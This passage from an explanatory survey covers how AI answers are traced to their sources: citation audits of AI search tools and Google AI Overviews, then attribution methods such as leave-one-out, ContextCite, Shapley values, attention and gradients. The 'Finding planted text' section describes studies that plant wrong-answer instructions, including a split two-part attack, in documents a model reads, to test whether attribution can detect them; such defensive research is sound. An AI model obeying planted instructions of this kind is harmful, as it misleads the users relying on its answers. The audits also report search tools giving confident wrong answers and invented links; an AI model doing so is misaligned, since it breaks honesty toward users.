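Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in March 2025. The test needed no entailment model because the researchers already knew the right answers. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

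The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. They also invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones, and a publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations.

The products tested have since changed, and invented links are now rare, as noted earlier. Identifying an excerpt is also an unusual task, so the results are weak evidence of how well citations support ordinary answers.

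Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery studied the same question on a much larger scale, using Google's AI Overviews. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 overviews. They checked 98,020 claims against the text of the cited pages and found that 11.0% were unsupported. Petrova (2026) reported this as one claim in nine in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, an article for the news site PsyPost.

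The cited pages did not address 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another over 1.4%. The credibility of the cited sites was almost unrelated to whether the claims were supported, so citing more credible sites would probably not solve the problem of unsupported claims.

The 11.0% figure is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. The researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which some overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. A correct temperature could also count as unsupported if the cited page changed before the researchers saved it. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, only 48% of claims counted as supported, compared with 95% in health.

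False alarms seem to have been less of a problem than in the example of the 900 claims. Two people reviewed 60 of the checker's unfavorable verdicts and agreed with all of them, but they compared the claims with the references the checker had matched to them, so they might have missed support elsewhere. They reviewed just 40 favorable verdicts, too few to rule out a small error rate. Since 89% of all verdicts were favorable, even a small error rate among them would noticeably increase the number of unsupported claims.

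Another 2026 analysis, by the AI startup Oumi for the *New York Times*, appears to give a far worse result. Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches, using short factual questions with known answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the accuracy of AI Overviews rose from 85% with Google's Gemini 2 model to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

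The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) describes an overview about the Bob Marley Museum in Jamaica, which opened in 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook post that didn't mention the opening, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports Google's objection that the analysis used one AI model to grade another on a benchmark with errors in its answer key. Those errors would mainly affect the accuracy figures, because checking an overview against its links doesn't require a key. The objection to AI grading applies to almost every large audit, and the remedy is to have people review a sample of the verdicts.

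The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest, because those figures count different things. Oumi states that about half of all overviews contained facts that their cited sources didn't support. In the study by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. An average overview contains about 13 claims, so even a fairly low error rate per claim is enough to put an unsupported claim in more than half of overviews.

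### Support without influence

In Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's study, one claim that passed the check was that Ryan Coogler had won his first Oscar, for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A cited page explicitly included this fact, but as in the earlier Super Bowl example, the match doesn't show whether the model used the page or its memory.

The ceremony took place in March 2026, so if the model's training ended earlier, its training data could not have included the result. It must have found the name in its context, unless it guessed. But we can only conclude this if we know when the model was trained, which comparing the claim with the page can't reveal. The date wouldn't help with an older fact, such as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened.

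Even the Oscar example doesn't show which page the model used. The typical overview in the study cited eight pages, and several pages about the Oscars would probably name the same winner. An entailment model could confirm that each of them supports the claim, but it couldn't identify which ones affected the answer. Scores that measure a passage's similarity to the answer have the same limitation, as a later section shows. Finding out which pages affected the answer requires changing what the model reads.

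## What does removing a passage reveal about its influence?

Removing a passage and rerunning the model works well for testing whether the answer relied on that passage, provided no other passage contains the fact the answer needed. The test can mislead when several passages contain that fact, as when several pages name the same Oscar winner. Several newer methods try to solve this problem.

### Removing one passage at a time

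The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each passage in turn and scores it by how much the answer's log-probability drops. This drop is the measure of reliance from the first section.

The log-probabilities with and without the passage are for the same answer. After removing the passage, the researcher feeds the original answer into the model and records the probability of each token, instead of generating a new answer. If the original answer was "It premiered in 1791", the model without the passage might give "1790" a higher probability than "1791" after "in", but the researcher still records the probability of "1791". This is fixed-answer scoring, which research papers call teacher forcing.

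Fixed-answer scoring detects changes in probability that are too small to alter the text. It is also faster than generating a new answer, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once but has to generate new ones one by one.

The cost still adds up, because leave-one-out takes one run for each passage plus one for the full context. A context of 100 sentences needs 101 runs. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts:

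- Removing the 50th sentence doesn't affect the model's calculations for the first 49, so AttriBoT stores and reuses them. This made scoring about 1.6 times faster.
- It can remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs with the highest scores.
- It can use a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88.

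Together, the shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times faster, with some loss of accuracy. Scoring an answer then takes about a thirtieth as long as generating it with the large model. But Liu and colleagues judge AttriBoT mainly by how well it reproduces leave-one-out scores, so it shares any faults those scores have.

### Removing many passages at random

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes about half the context at a time. It usually treats each sentence as a separate passage and works as follows:

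1. Pick a random subset of the sentences, giving each a 50% chance of staying in.
2. Run the model with the question and only those sentences, and record the probability of the original answer.
3. Repeat with new random subsets, for example 32 times in total.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the answer's probability from the sentences present. It gives every sentence a weight and adds up the weights of the sentences in the subset, plus a constant.
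5. Use the weights as attribution scores.

The linear model predicts log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) instead of the probability *p* because a sum of weights can take any value, but a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. The resulting "sparse" model suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

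Sparsity, meaning that only a few sentences affect the answer much, is also why ContextCite needs so few runs. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would have no unique solution with results from only 32 runs, because each of the 98 sentences has an unknown weight. But only two sentences mattered much, and the answer's probabilities fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present. The effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well.

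In theory, the number of runs ContextCite needs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that influence the answer, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset, average 166 sentences. Leave-one-out would need about 167 runs for an article of that length, while ContextCite can work with 32.

The same runs can also provide scores for each statement in the answer, because every run gives a probability for every token. In one example, the model answered "Steven Wilson" when asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The top-scoring sentences included one that names his album, one that gives its 2011 release date and one that mentions his work with King Crimson.

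Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution scores with two measures. One is the top-*k* log-probability drop, which is how much the answer's log-probability falls when the *k* highest-scoring passages are removed together. A bigger drop means the method found passages that mattered more. No method can beat leave-one-out when *k* is 1, because leave-one-out has already measured the drop from removing each passage on its own.

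The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all of a method's scores, including the low ones. For each of a fresh set of random subsets of the passages, it adds up the passages' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities with each subset, and its maximum is 1. Suppose a method scores passage A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. The method predicts that the answer is most probable with A and B, less probable with A and C, and least probable with B and C. If the actual probabilities follow that order, the LDS is 1.

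Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA, a set of news articles to summarize, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity. Its scores also had a high linear datamodeling score (LDS), and using up to 256 subsets could improve the scores further. A later section examines whether these measures are fair tests.

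Results from another research group suggest that using too few subsets can make ContextCite worse at finding influential sentences. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, applied ContextCite to news summaries by a Llama 3 model. Removing the sentences ContextCite ranked highest lowered the summary's log-probability by 1.38 when it used 64 subsets, but only by 0.88 when it used 8. Removing sentences chosen by their similarity to the summary lowered it by 0.46.

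ContextCite can also help check whether the context supports an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that ContextCite scored highest and asked whether they justified its answer. The model's responses separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than when it had the whole context.

### When two passages say the same thing

Suppose passages A and B both say that *The Magic Flute* premiered in 1791. The probability of the model's answer is about 5% with neither passage (log-probability −3.00), 78% with either one alone (−0.25) and 82% with both (−0.20). The model therefore clearly relied on having at least one of them.

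Leave-one-out removes one passage at a time and keeps the other. Removing either A or B lowers the log-probability from −0.20 to −0.25, so each passage scores only 0.05. These scores alone might suggest that the model answered from memory, although removing both passages would lower the log-probability by 2.80.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together, avoids this mistake. A passage's score is its average contribution across every order in which the passages can be added, one at a time, to an empty context. If A comes first, it raises the log-probability from −3.00 to −0.25, a gain of 2.75. If A comes second, it adds only 0.05. The average is 1.40. B also gets 1.40, and the two scores add up to the full effect of 2.80.

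The opposite problem arises when neither passage is enough by itself. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model needs both to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. Suppose the answer's log-probability is −3.00 with neither passage, −2.90 with either one and −0.20 with both.

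| | Passages that repeat each other | Passages that work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with neither | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Log-probability with one | −0.25 | −2.90 |
| Log-probability with both | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0.05 | 2.70 |
| Gain from each passage alone | 2.75 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value of each | 1.40 | 1.40 |

For Alice and Charlie, leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 2.70. The scores add up to 5.40, nearly twice the total effect, because removing either passage loses almost all the benefit of having both. Testing each passage alone understates the effect, giving each a score of just 0.10.

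The Shapley value is 1.40 in both columns, so it can't show whether the passages repeat each other or depend on each other. That difference can matter to someone trying to fix an error. If the airline's chatbot was given two outdated pages that both said customers have 90 days, deleting one would change almost nothing, as its leave-one-out score of 0.05 correctly predicts. But it would be wrong to conclude from the low scores that neither page influenced the answer.

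For *n* passages, the Shapley value of passage *i* is:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every subset *S* of the other passages, |*S*| is the number of passages in *S*, and *v* is the answer's log-probability or probability when the model is given only those passages. The fraction with factorials is the share of all passage orders in which exactly the passages in *S* come before *i*. An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset, which takes more than a million runs for 20 passages, so researchers usually estimate the value from a sample of random orders.

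ContextCite handles a pair of duplicates but works less well as the number of copies grows. Suppose five passages state the same fact and any one is enough to support the answer. The answer's probability falls only if all five are missing, which happens in 1 of 32 random subsets on average. A run with 32 subsets might include none of these. Even with unlimited subsets, a linear fit without the penalty would give each copy about a sixteenth of the total effect, while the Shapley value would give each a fifth.

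Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few subsets to check its predictions before trusting the scores.

### Finding planted text

Wang and colleagues' method, TracLLM, makes Shapley values practical to compute for long contexts by searching in stages. To find the five most influential passages in an 11,000-word document, it might start by dividing about 110 passages into eight groups. It estimates a Shapley value for each group, keeps the five with the highest values, splits each in half and repeats until every remaining group is a single passage.

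To combine the results, TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of a passage's contributions, because a passage that works only in combination contributes little in many orders. It then runs the search with two other methods, leave-one-out and testing each passage alone, and takes the highest score for each passage. In the examples above, averaging only the largest contributions would give each passage 2.75 or 2.70 instead of 1.40. These scores help find influential passages, but they no longer divide the total effect among the passages.

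To test TracLLM, Wang and colleagues planted an instruction to give a certain wrong answer at five random places in each document. They split the documents into 100-word passages and used each method to pick the five that contributed most to Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answer. The table gives results for documents from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts. Precision is the share of picked passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of passages with planted text that were picked.

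| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley value from 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| ContextCite with 500 subsets | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

Recall could not always reach 1, because an instruction could be split across two passages, leaving more than five passages to find. Leave-one-out did badly because, as the *Magic Flute* example suggests, removing one copy makes little difference when four others remain. A Shapley estimate from 20 random orders was as accurate as TracLLM but took 1,876 seconds.

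Testing each passage alone was about a hundred times faster than TracLLM and just as accurate, because each copy of the instruction could produce the wrong answer by itself. But when the researchers split the attack into two texts, one stating that Bob's favorite phrase was "No idea" and the other telling the model to output Bob's favorite phrase, testing passages alone found only 14% of the planted passages, compared with 95% for TracLLM.

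Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran similar tests with a single planted instruction. They state that ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time, but their detailed results include lower rates. The rate was 98.8% for an automatically optimized attack on Llama-3-8B. On a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, it was 90% for handwritten attacks and 85% for optimized ones, with only about 20 examples of each.

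Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, that contained a planted text designed to cause a refusal. ContextCite gave the highest score to a different sentence, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. Although this looked like a failure, the model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

Planted instructions are easier to identify than most passages, because a successful one overrides the rest of the context. These results therefore don't show how well the methods would rank ten ordinary web pages that each had a small effect on an answer.

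### Getting scores from fewer runs

ContextCite chooses its subsets without regard to earlier results, whereas Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use each result to choose the next subset. The title refers to a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays on slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

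The CAMAB method keeps an estimate of each sentence's weight and how uncertain it is. Before every run, it draws a plausible set of weights at random and includes the sentences whose drawn weights are positive. A sentence that seems helpful therefore appears in most subsets, while one with an uncertain effect appears in some.

Pan and colleagues compared CAMAB with SHAP, a widely used way of approximating Shapley values, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They measured the top-*k* drop per token of the answer:

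| Runs | CAMAB, top 1 | SHAP, top 1 | CAMAB, top 5 | SHAP, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.501 | 0.265 | 0.647 | 0.414 |
| 40 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| 60 | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.520 | 0.730 | 0.747 |

CAMAB has a large advantage at 20 runs, but by 100 runs it almost disappears for the top sentence and reverses for the top five. Pan and colleagues report that CAMAB needs up to 30% fewer runs, but acknowledge that it can settle on a poor solution in noisy or ambiguous cases. Duplicated facts may be one such case, because once one copy has a high weight, it will be in nearly every subset and the other copies will add little.

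Xiao and colleagues developed TokenShapley, which avoids rerunning the model on subsets. For each token in the context, it stores a list of numbers that represents the text just before that token. To explain a token in the answer, such as "1791", it finds the places in the context where the preceding text is most similar to the answer so far. Each match counts as a vote for the token that came next. This voting is simple enough for TokenShapley to calculate exact Shapley values for the votes.

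However, TokenShapley computes Shapley values for the vote, not for the language model's probabilities. A context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token, so a passage that led the model to answer "1791" without containing that number would get no positive score for it. This makes TokenShapley closer to a sophisticated text match than to an ablation.

On QuoteSum, a dataset in which people marked the source passage for each key phrase, TokenShapley chose the right passage 92.5% of the time for Llama 3, compared with 83.9% for a method that directly compares the model's hidden states. But when Xiao and colleagues removed the sentences that TokenShapley scored highest from news articles, the log-probability of Llama 3's summaries fell by only 1.01, compared with 1.38 when they removed those chosen by ContextCite with 64 subsets.

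### Should repeated passages get less credit?

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) worry that attribution methods give repeated text too much credit. They imagine someone asking the way to a café. One person says to turn left, a second repeats this, and a third says to take the second right. If the walker turns left, an explanation that credits all three equally is wrong. Crediting the repetition could also suggest that independent sources agreed.

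RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation) scores a passage using conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about the model's output when the rest of the context is already known. It then divides each passage's amount by the total so that the scores add up to 1.

In the café example, Sengupta and colleagues want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none, but their method gives both zero because neither adds anything once the other has spoken. They prove that this holds for any exact duplicates. RISE therefore fails on duplicates just as leave-one-out does. If passages A and B were identical, it would give neither any credit for the premiere date.

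Sengupta and colleagues tested RISE with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on questions from the reading dataset SQuAD. They duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of the prompt, and compared the scores only when the model's output stayed the same. Rank stability measures how well the scores kept their order, top-5 overlap measures how many of the five highest-scoring parts remained in the top five, and "Dup-Split" measures how far the credit spread across copies. The comparison included a perturbation method, which removes parts of the prompt as leave-one-out does.

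| Method | Rank stability (higher is better) | Top-5 overlap (higher is better) | Dup-Split (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that RISE is better at suppressing redundancy. RISE beat perturbation on Dup-Split, but attention beat RISE on all three measures. An appendix gives much better figures for RISE, with Dup-Split between 0.06 and 0.10 and rank stability around 0.7. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results.

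A second test used 30 examples with overlapping passages. It compared the effect of removing the two highest-scoring parts of the prompt with the effect of removing the two lowest-scoring parts. The gap in log-probability was 3.79 for RISE and −3.15 for attention. Leave-one-out also scored 3.79, and its other results were identical to RISE's, including the margins of error, so this test gives no reason to prefer RISE.

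In one example, perturbation gave 92% of the credit to the user's question, while a light version of RISE gave it almost none. Perturbation gives the question so much credit because removing it makes any particular answer improbable. A simpler solution is to keep the question in place and score only the passages, as ContextCite does.

The concern about repetition is reasonable even though the evidence for RISE is weak. One alternative is to find passages that say the same thing and remove them as a group. In the *Magic Flute* example, A and B would score 2.80 as a group, and a reader could see that the group contains two copies of one fact.

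### Other limits of removal

The choice of units can change the scores even when the text stays the same. If A and B were paragraphs of one document, removing the whole document would give it a score of 2.80, while removing the paragraphs one at a time would give each a score of 0.05. AttriBoT's shortcut of testing paragraphs before sentences relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA, but they would not be close for a paragraph that states a fact twice.

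Removing smaller units of text locates influence more precisely, but smaller units depend more on one another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If a researcher removes the second sentence, "he" refers to John, so the ablation creates a false statement as well as removing a true one. Replacing a passage instead of deleting it causes different problems, which a later section covers.

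ContextCite's scores were less accurate for single words than for sentences, as measured by LDS. In one example, a model reported that no points were scored in the third quarter of a football game. The word "scoreless" got a score of 14.1 in the phrase about the third quarter, but it also got 7.09 in a phrase about the first quarter, which was irrelevant to the question.

Fixed-answer scoring also measures the probability of one particular wording, though the same claim can be worded many ways. Suppose one passage says the opera "was first performed in 1791" and another says it "had its premiere in 1791". If the answer says "first performed", the first passage may score higher because it made that wording more likely, even though both passages supply the date. In a long answer, changes in the probability of many tokens that reflect only style can add up to more than the change in the one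 token that states the fact. Scoring only the date would reduce this problem.

Scoring one part of an answer can hide its reliance on a passage. Consider the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method scores the second sentence, the first is still in the model's input. Removing the passage that gave the birth year may then have little effect, because the model can calculate the age from the first sentence. The passage would get a low score even though the age came from it indirectly. A low score can also mean that the model learned the fact in training.

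Finally, fixed-answer scoring requires access that many closed AI services don't provide. Pan and colleagues report that many commercial services supply token log-probabilities but some don't. Even a service that gives probabilities for text it generates may not be able to score an existing answer under a new context. Sengupta and colleagues used open models for this reason.

Where probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can have the model write a new answer after each removal and compare it with the original. Wang and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in the test about Bob's favorite phrase, using BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share. Shared wording is a crude guide to meaning. If the original answer is "It premiered in 1791", then "It premiered in 1691" would match it better than "The first performance was in 1791", even though only the second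 has the right date.

Another option is to score the closed model's answer with an open model, much as AttriBoT uses a small Llama model in place of a large one. Liu and colleagues tested this substitution only within families of models that share a design and training data. A model from another company may have learned different facts, so its scores could show which passages it would have needed, not which ones the closed model used.

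## What do attention, gradients and internal activations reveal?

Someone who has a model's weights can also look inside the model, as it processes the text, for signs that it relies on a particular source. Most internal signals are easy to collect because the model already computes them. They show where information could have traveled, but finding out whether it affected the answer takes more work.

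### What an attention weight measures

Before a model writes a token, each attention head assigns a weight to every earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. The head multiplies each weight by a vector (a list of numbers) calculated from that token's hidden state, then adds up the results. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as:

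α₁*f*(*x*₁) + α₂*f*(*x*₂) + …

Here α is a token's attention weight, *x* is its hidden state and *f*(*x*) is the vector calculated from *x*. Pictures of attention usually show only α, but a token's contribution also depends on the length of *f*(*x*). *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20. The result has length 2, twice that of a vector of length 1 given the head's entire weight.

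Large attention weights often go to tokens that contribute little. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT, an early language model, on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. The marker that separates two paragraphs received very large weights, but its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest, so the attention heads took little from it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 7B, where weight placed on the marker at the start of the text lets a head contribute almost nothing. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) presents evidence that such vectors still have an effect, because they add a shared bias to every token's output. This shared bias doesn't help identify which passage mattered.

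Even when a token makes a large contribution, the information it carries may come from earlier text, because after the first layer a token's hidden state contains information from the tokens before it. For example, if passage A gives the date of an opera's premiere and passage B comes next, a head that attends to the last word of passage B may be picking up a date that came from passage A.

Later layers can also cancel or lose information that an attention head has collected. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied answers that contradicted their source passages or went beyond them. They concluded that the main cause was the model losing information its heads had attended to, rather than the heads failing to attend to it.

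### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with one attention layer on top. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and its leave-one-out score was about 0.3. The correlation with gradients was 0.37, but rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. This fits the explanation that attention is hard to interpret when a network mixes information between words.

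Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that led to the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", while the alternative weights highlighted "was". They argued that the two words couldn't both be responsible, so highlighting either one as the reason would be misleading.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each review after training, so no trained model had produced the alternative weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, the alternatives were less extreme.

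They then tested the weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. For diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.753, compared with 0.503 for the alternative weights and 0.404 for equal weights. But for classifying anemia, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator", and that conclusion has held up well. The dispute is now mostly of historical interest, because the networks it concerned had a single set of attention weights. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so anyone using its attention has to choose which heads to use.

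### Learning which heads to use

The simplest way to combine attention heads is to average them. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show why this can fail in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal in a football game, and its answer listed his three field goals. One head attended strongly to the three distances in the passage, "27", "21" and "25", while two others attended to unrelated words.

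Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient and scores a passage as follows:

score = Σ θ(*h*) × attention(*h*)

The sum covers every head *h*. The attention term adds up the head's weights on the passage's tokens and averages the total over the answer's tokens. The coefficient θ(*h*) is large for heads whose attention predicts what happens when a passage is removed.

AT2 learns the coefficients with the same kind of ablation as ContextCite. For each of 2,000 examples, it blocks a random half of the context 32 times and records the probability of the original answer each time. It then adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining text correlate as closely as possible with those probabilities. This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

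Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets. AT2 performed about as well on both top-*k* drop and LDS as a new linear model fitted to each answer with many ablations. It consistently beat gradients and average attention, and average attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so an operator may not need to retrain AT2 for each use.

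AT2's scores simply add up, like ContextCite's, so AT2 has the same difficulty with repeated facts.

### Tracing an answer with gradients

A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when an input changes very slightly. For a language model, the output might be the probability of "1791", and the input might be the numbers that represent one word of a passage. One backward calculation through the model gives the gradients for every word in the context, without removing any text.

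Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combine gradients with one large ablation. Their method, MIRAGE, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the finished answer with all the passages, then with none of them.
2. For each token in the answer, measure how much the model's probabilities for that position differ between the two runs. Keep the tokens with large differences.
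3. For each of these tokens, find the token that the model would have preferred without the passages.
4. Calculate the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' probabilities, with the passages in place, for every token in the context.
5. Keep the context tokens with the largest gradients and cite the documents that contain them.

The measure in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible next token, it divides the token's probability with the passages by its probability without them, takes the log of that ratio, and multiplies the log by the probability with the passages. The divergence is the sum of these results over all possible tokens, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

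Suppose the model is about to write the year in "It premiered in 1791". With the passages, it gives "1791" a probability of 80%, "1790" 10% and everything else 10%. Without them, the probabilities are 5%, 60% and 35%. If we treat "everything else" as one token, the divergence is about 1.9. For the word "in", the probabilities would hardly change and the divergence would be close to zero.

MIRAGE would therefore trace "1791" but not "in". In steps 3 and 4, it then searches for the words that made the model produce "1791" rather than "1790", which is more specific than searching for what made "1791" likely. This partly prevents style from outweighing facts in long answers.

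Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human annotations of 1,144 examples in five languages. The citations matched the annotations 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after the researchers used 142 annotated examples to set MIRAGE's threshold. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters matched 84.2% when the text was first translated into English and 68.0% without translation.

These figures show that MIRAGE finds supporting documents about as well as a large entailment model. But as in CiteEval, the annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, not whether the model relied on it. If a model answered from memory, MIRAGE might correctly cite nothing and still be marked wrong.

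### When a large contribution has a small slope

Gradients can be tiny even when a passage had a large effect, which is called saturation. Suppose the probability of "1791" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* measures the evidence for that answer. Without the passage, *s* is −3 and the probability is about 5%. With it, *s* is 6 and the probability is 99.8%.

The slope of this curve is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the probability is 50%. The passage raised the probability by 95 percentage points, but with it in place the gradient is only about 0.0025, a hundredth of its maximum, because a slight change in the evidence no longer changes the probability much.

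MIRAGE is partly protected from saturation because it ranks context tokens separately for each answer token, and the ranking doesn't change if every gradient shrinks by the same factor. But saturation in one part of the model can shrink the gradients for some passages more than others. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient at several points between a blank input and the real one.

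### Self-repair and a correction

Disabling part of the model and measuring the effect avoids saturation, but other components may compensate for the disabled one, which is known as self-repair. For example, a backup attention head may take over. Layer normalization, which rescales hidden states between layers, also amplifies the remaining contributions when one is removed. A head may therefore seem unimportant when disabled even if it contributed much to the original answer.

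*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports another form of self-repair, within a single attention head. Its example has three tokens with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

An attention head calculates its weights from scores using softmax, a function that makes the weights add up to 1. If a researcher disables the first token's score, its weight moves to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Disabling only the second token's score also leaves the output at 1. The output changes only when both are disabled, just as the premiere date disappears only when both duplicate passages are removed.

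Gradients fail here too. With *s* for the weights and *g* for how strongly each weight affects the model's output, the gradient for the score of token *j* is:

*s*(*j*) × Σ *s*(*k*) × [*g*(*j*) − *g*(*k*)]

The sum covers all the other tokens *k*. For the first token in the example, the second token adds nothing because both have the same *g*, and the third adds nothing because its weight is zero. The first token's gradient is therefore exactly zero, even though that token supplies half the output.

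Edin and colleagues propose a correction called GIM, which changes the gradient calculation in three ways:

- It spreads the attention weights more evenly before calculating gradients through them, which approximates disabling several scores at once.
- It treats the rescaling in layer normalization as fixed.
- It halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if an input of 3 produces 12 and 15, their product is 180. The ordinary gradient estimates the input's effect as 360, because it counts the input twice.

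GIM was tested on a benchmark for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behavior, such as doing arithmetic or answering multiple-choice questions. On one measure, which scores how well the selected parts perform without the rest, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results on every task and 0.27 for a random selection. On a second measure, which ignores whether a part helps or hinders, GIM was only about as good as that earlier method.

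Edin and colleagues found self-repair within attention heads in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. But correcting for it seems to matter less than GIM's other two changes. In a test on yes-or-no questions about a passage, they measured the effect of removing the words that GIM scored highest. With Llama-3.2-1B, the full method scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 without the correction for attention, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the fixed rescaling. Integrated gradients scored 0.20.

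Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes any change will affect all the interacting scores together, which isn't always true. Its estimate would therefore mislead an engineer who planned to delete only one of two outdated pages.

### Detecting unsupported text from the inside

Other methods use internal signals to flag text that the passages don't support, without tracing it to a source. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, start from the idea that a model is more likely to make things up when it attends to its own answer instead of the context. For each head and each new token, they calculate:

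lookback ratio = *A*(context) / [*A*(context) + *A*(answer)]

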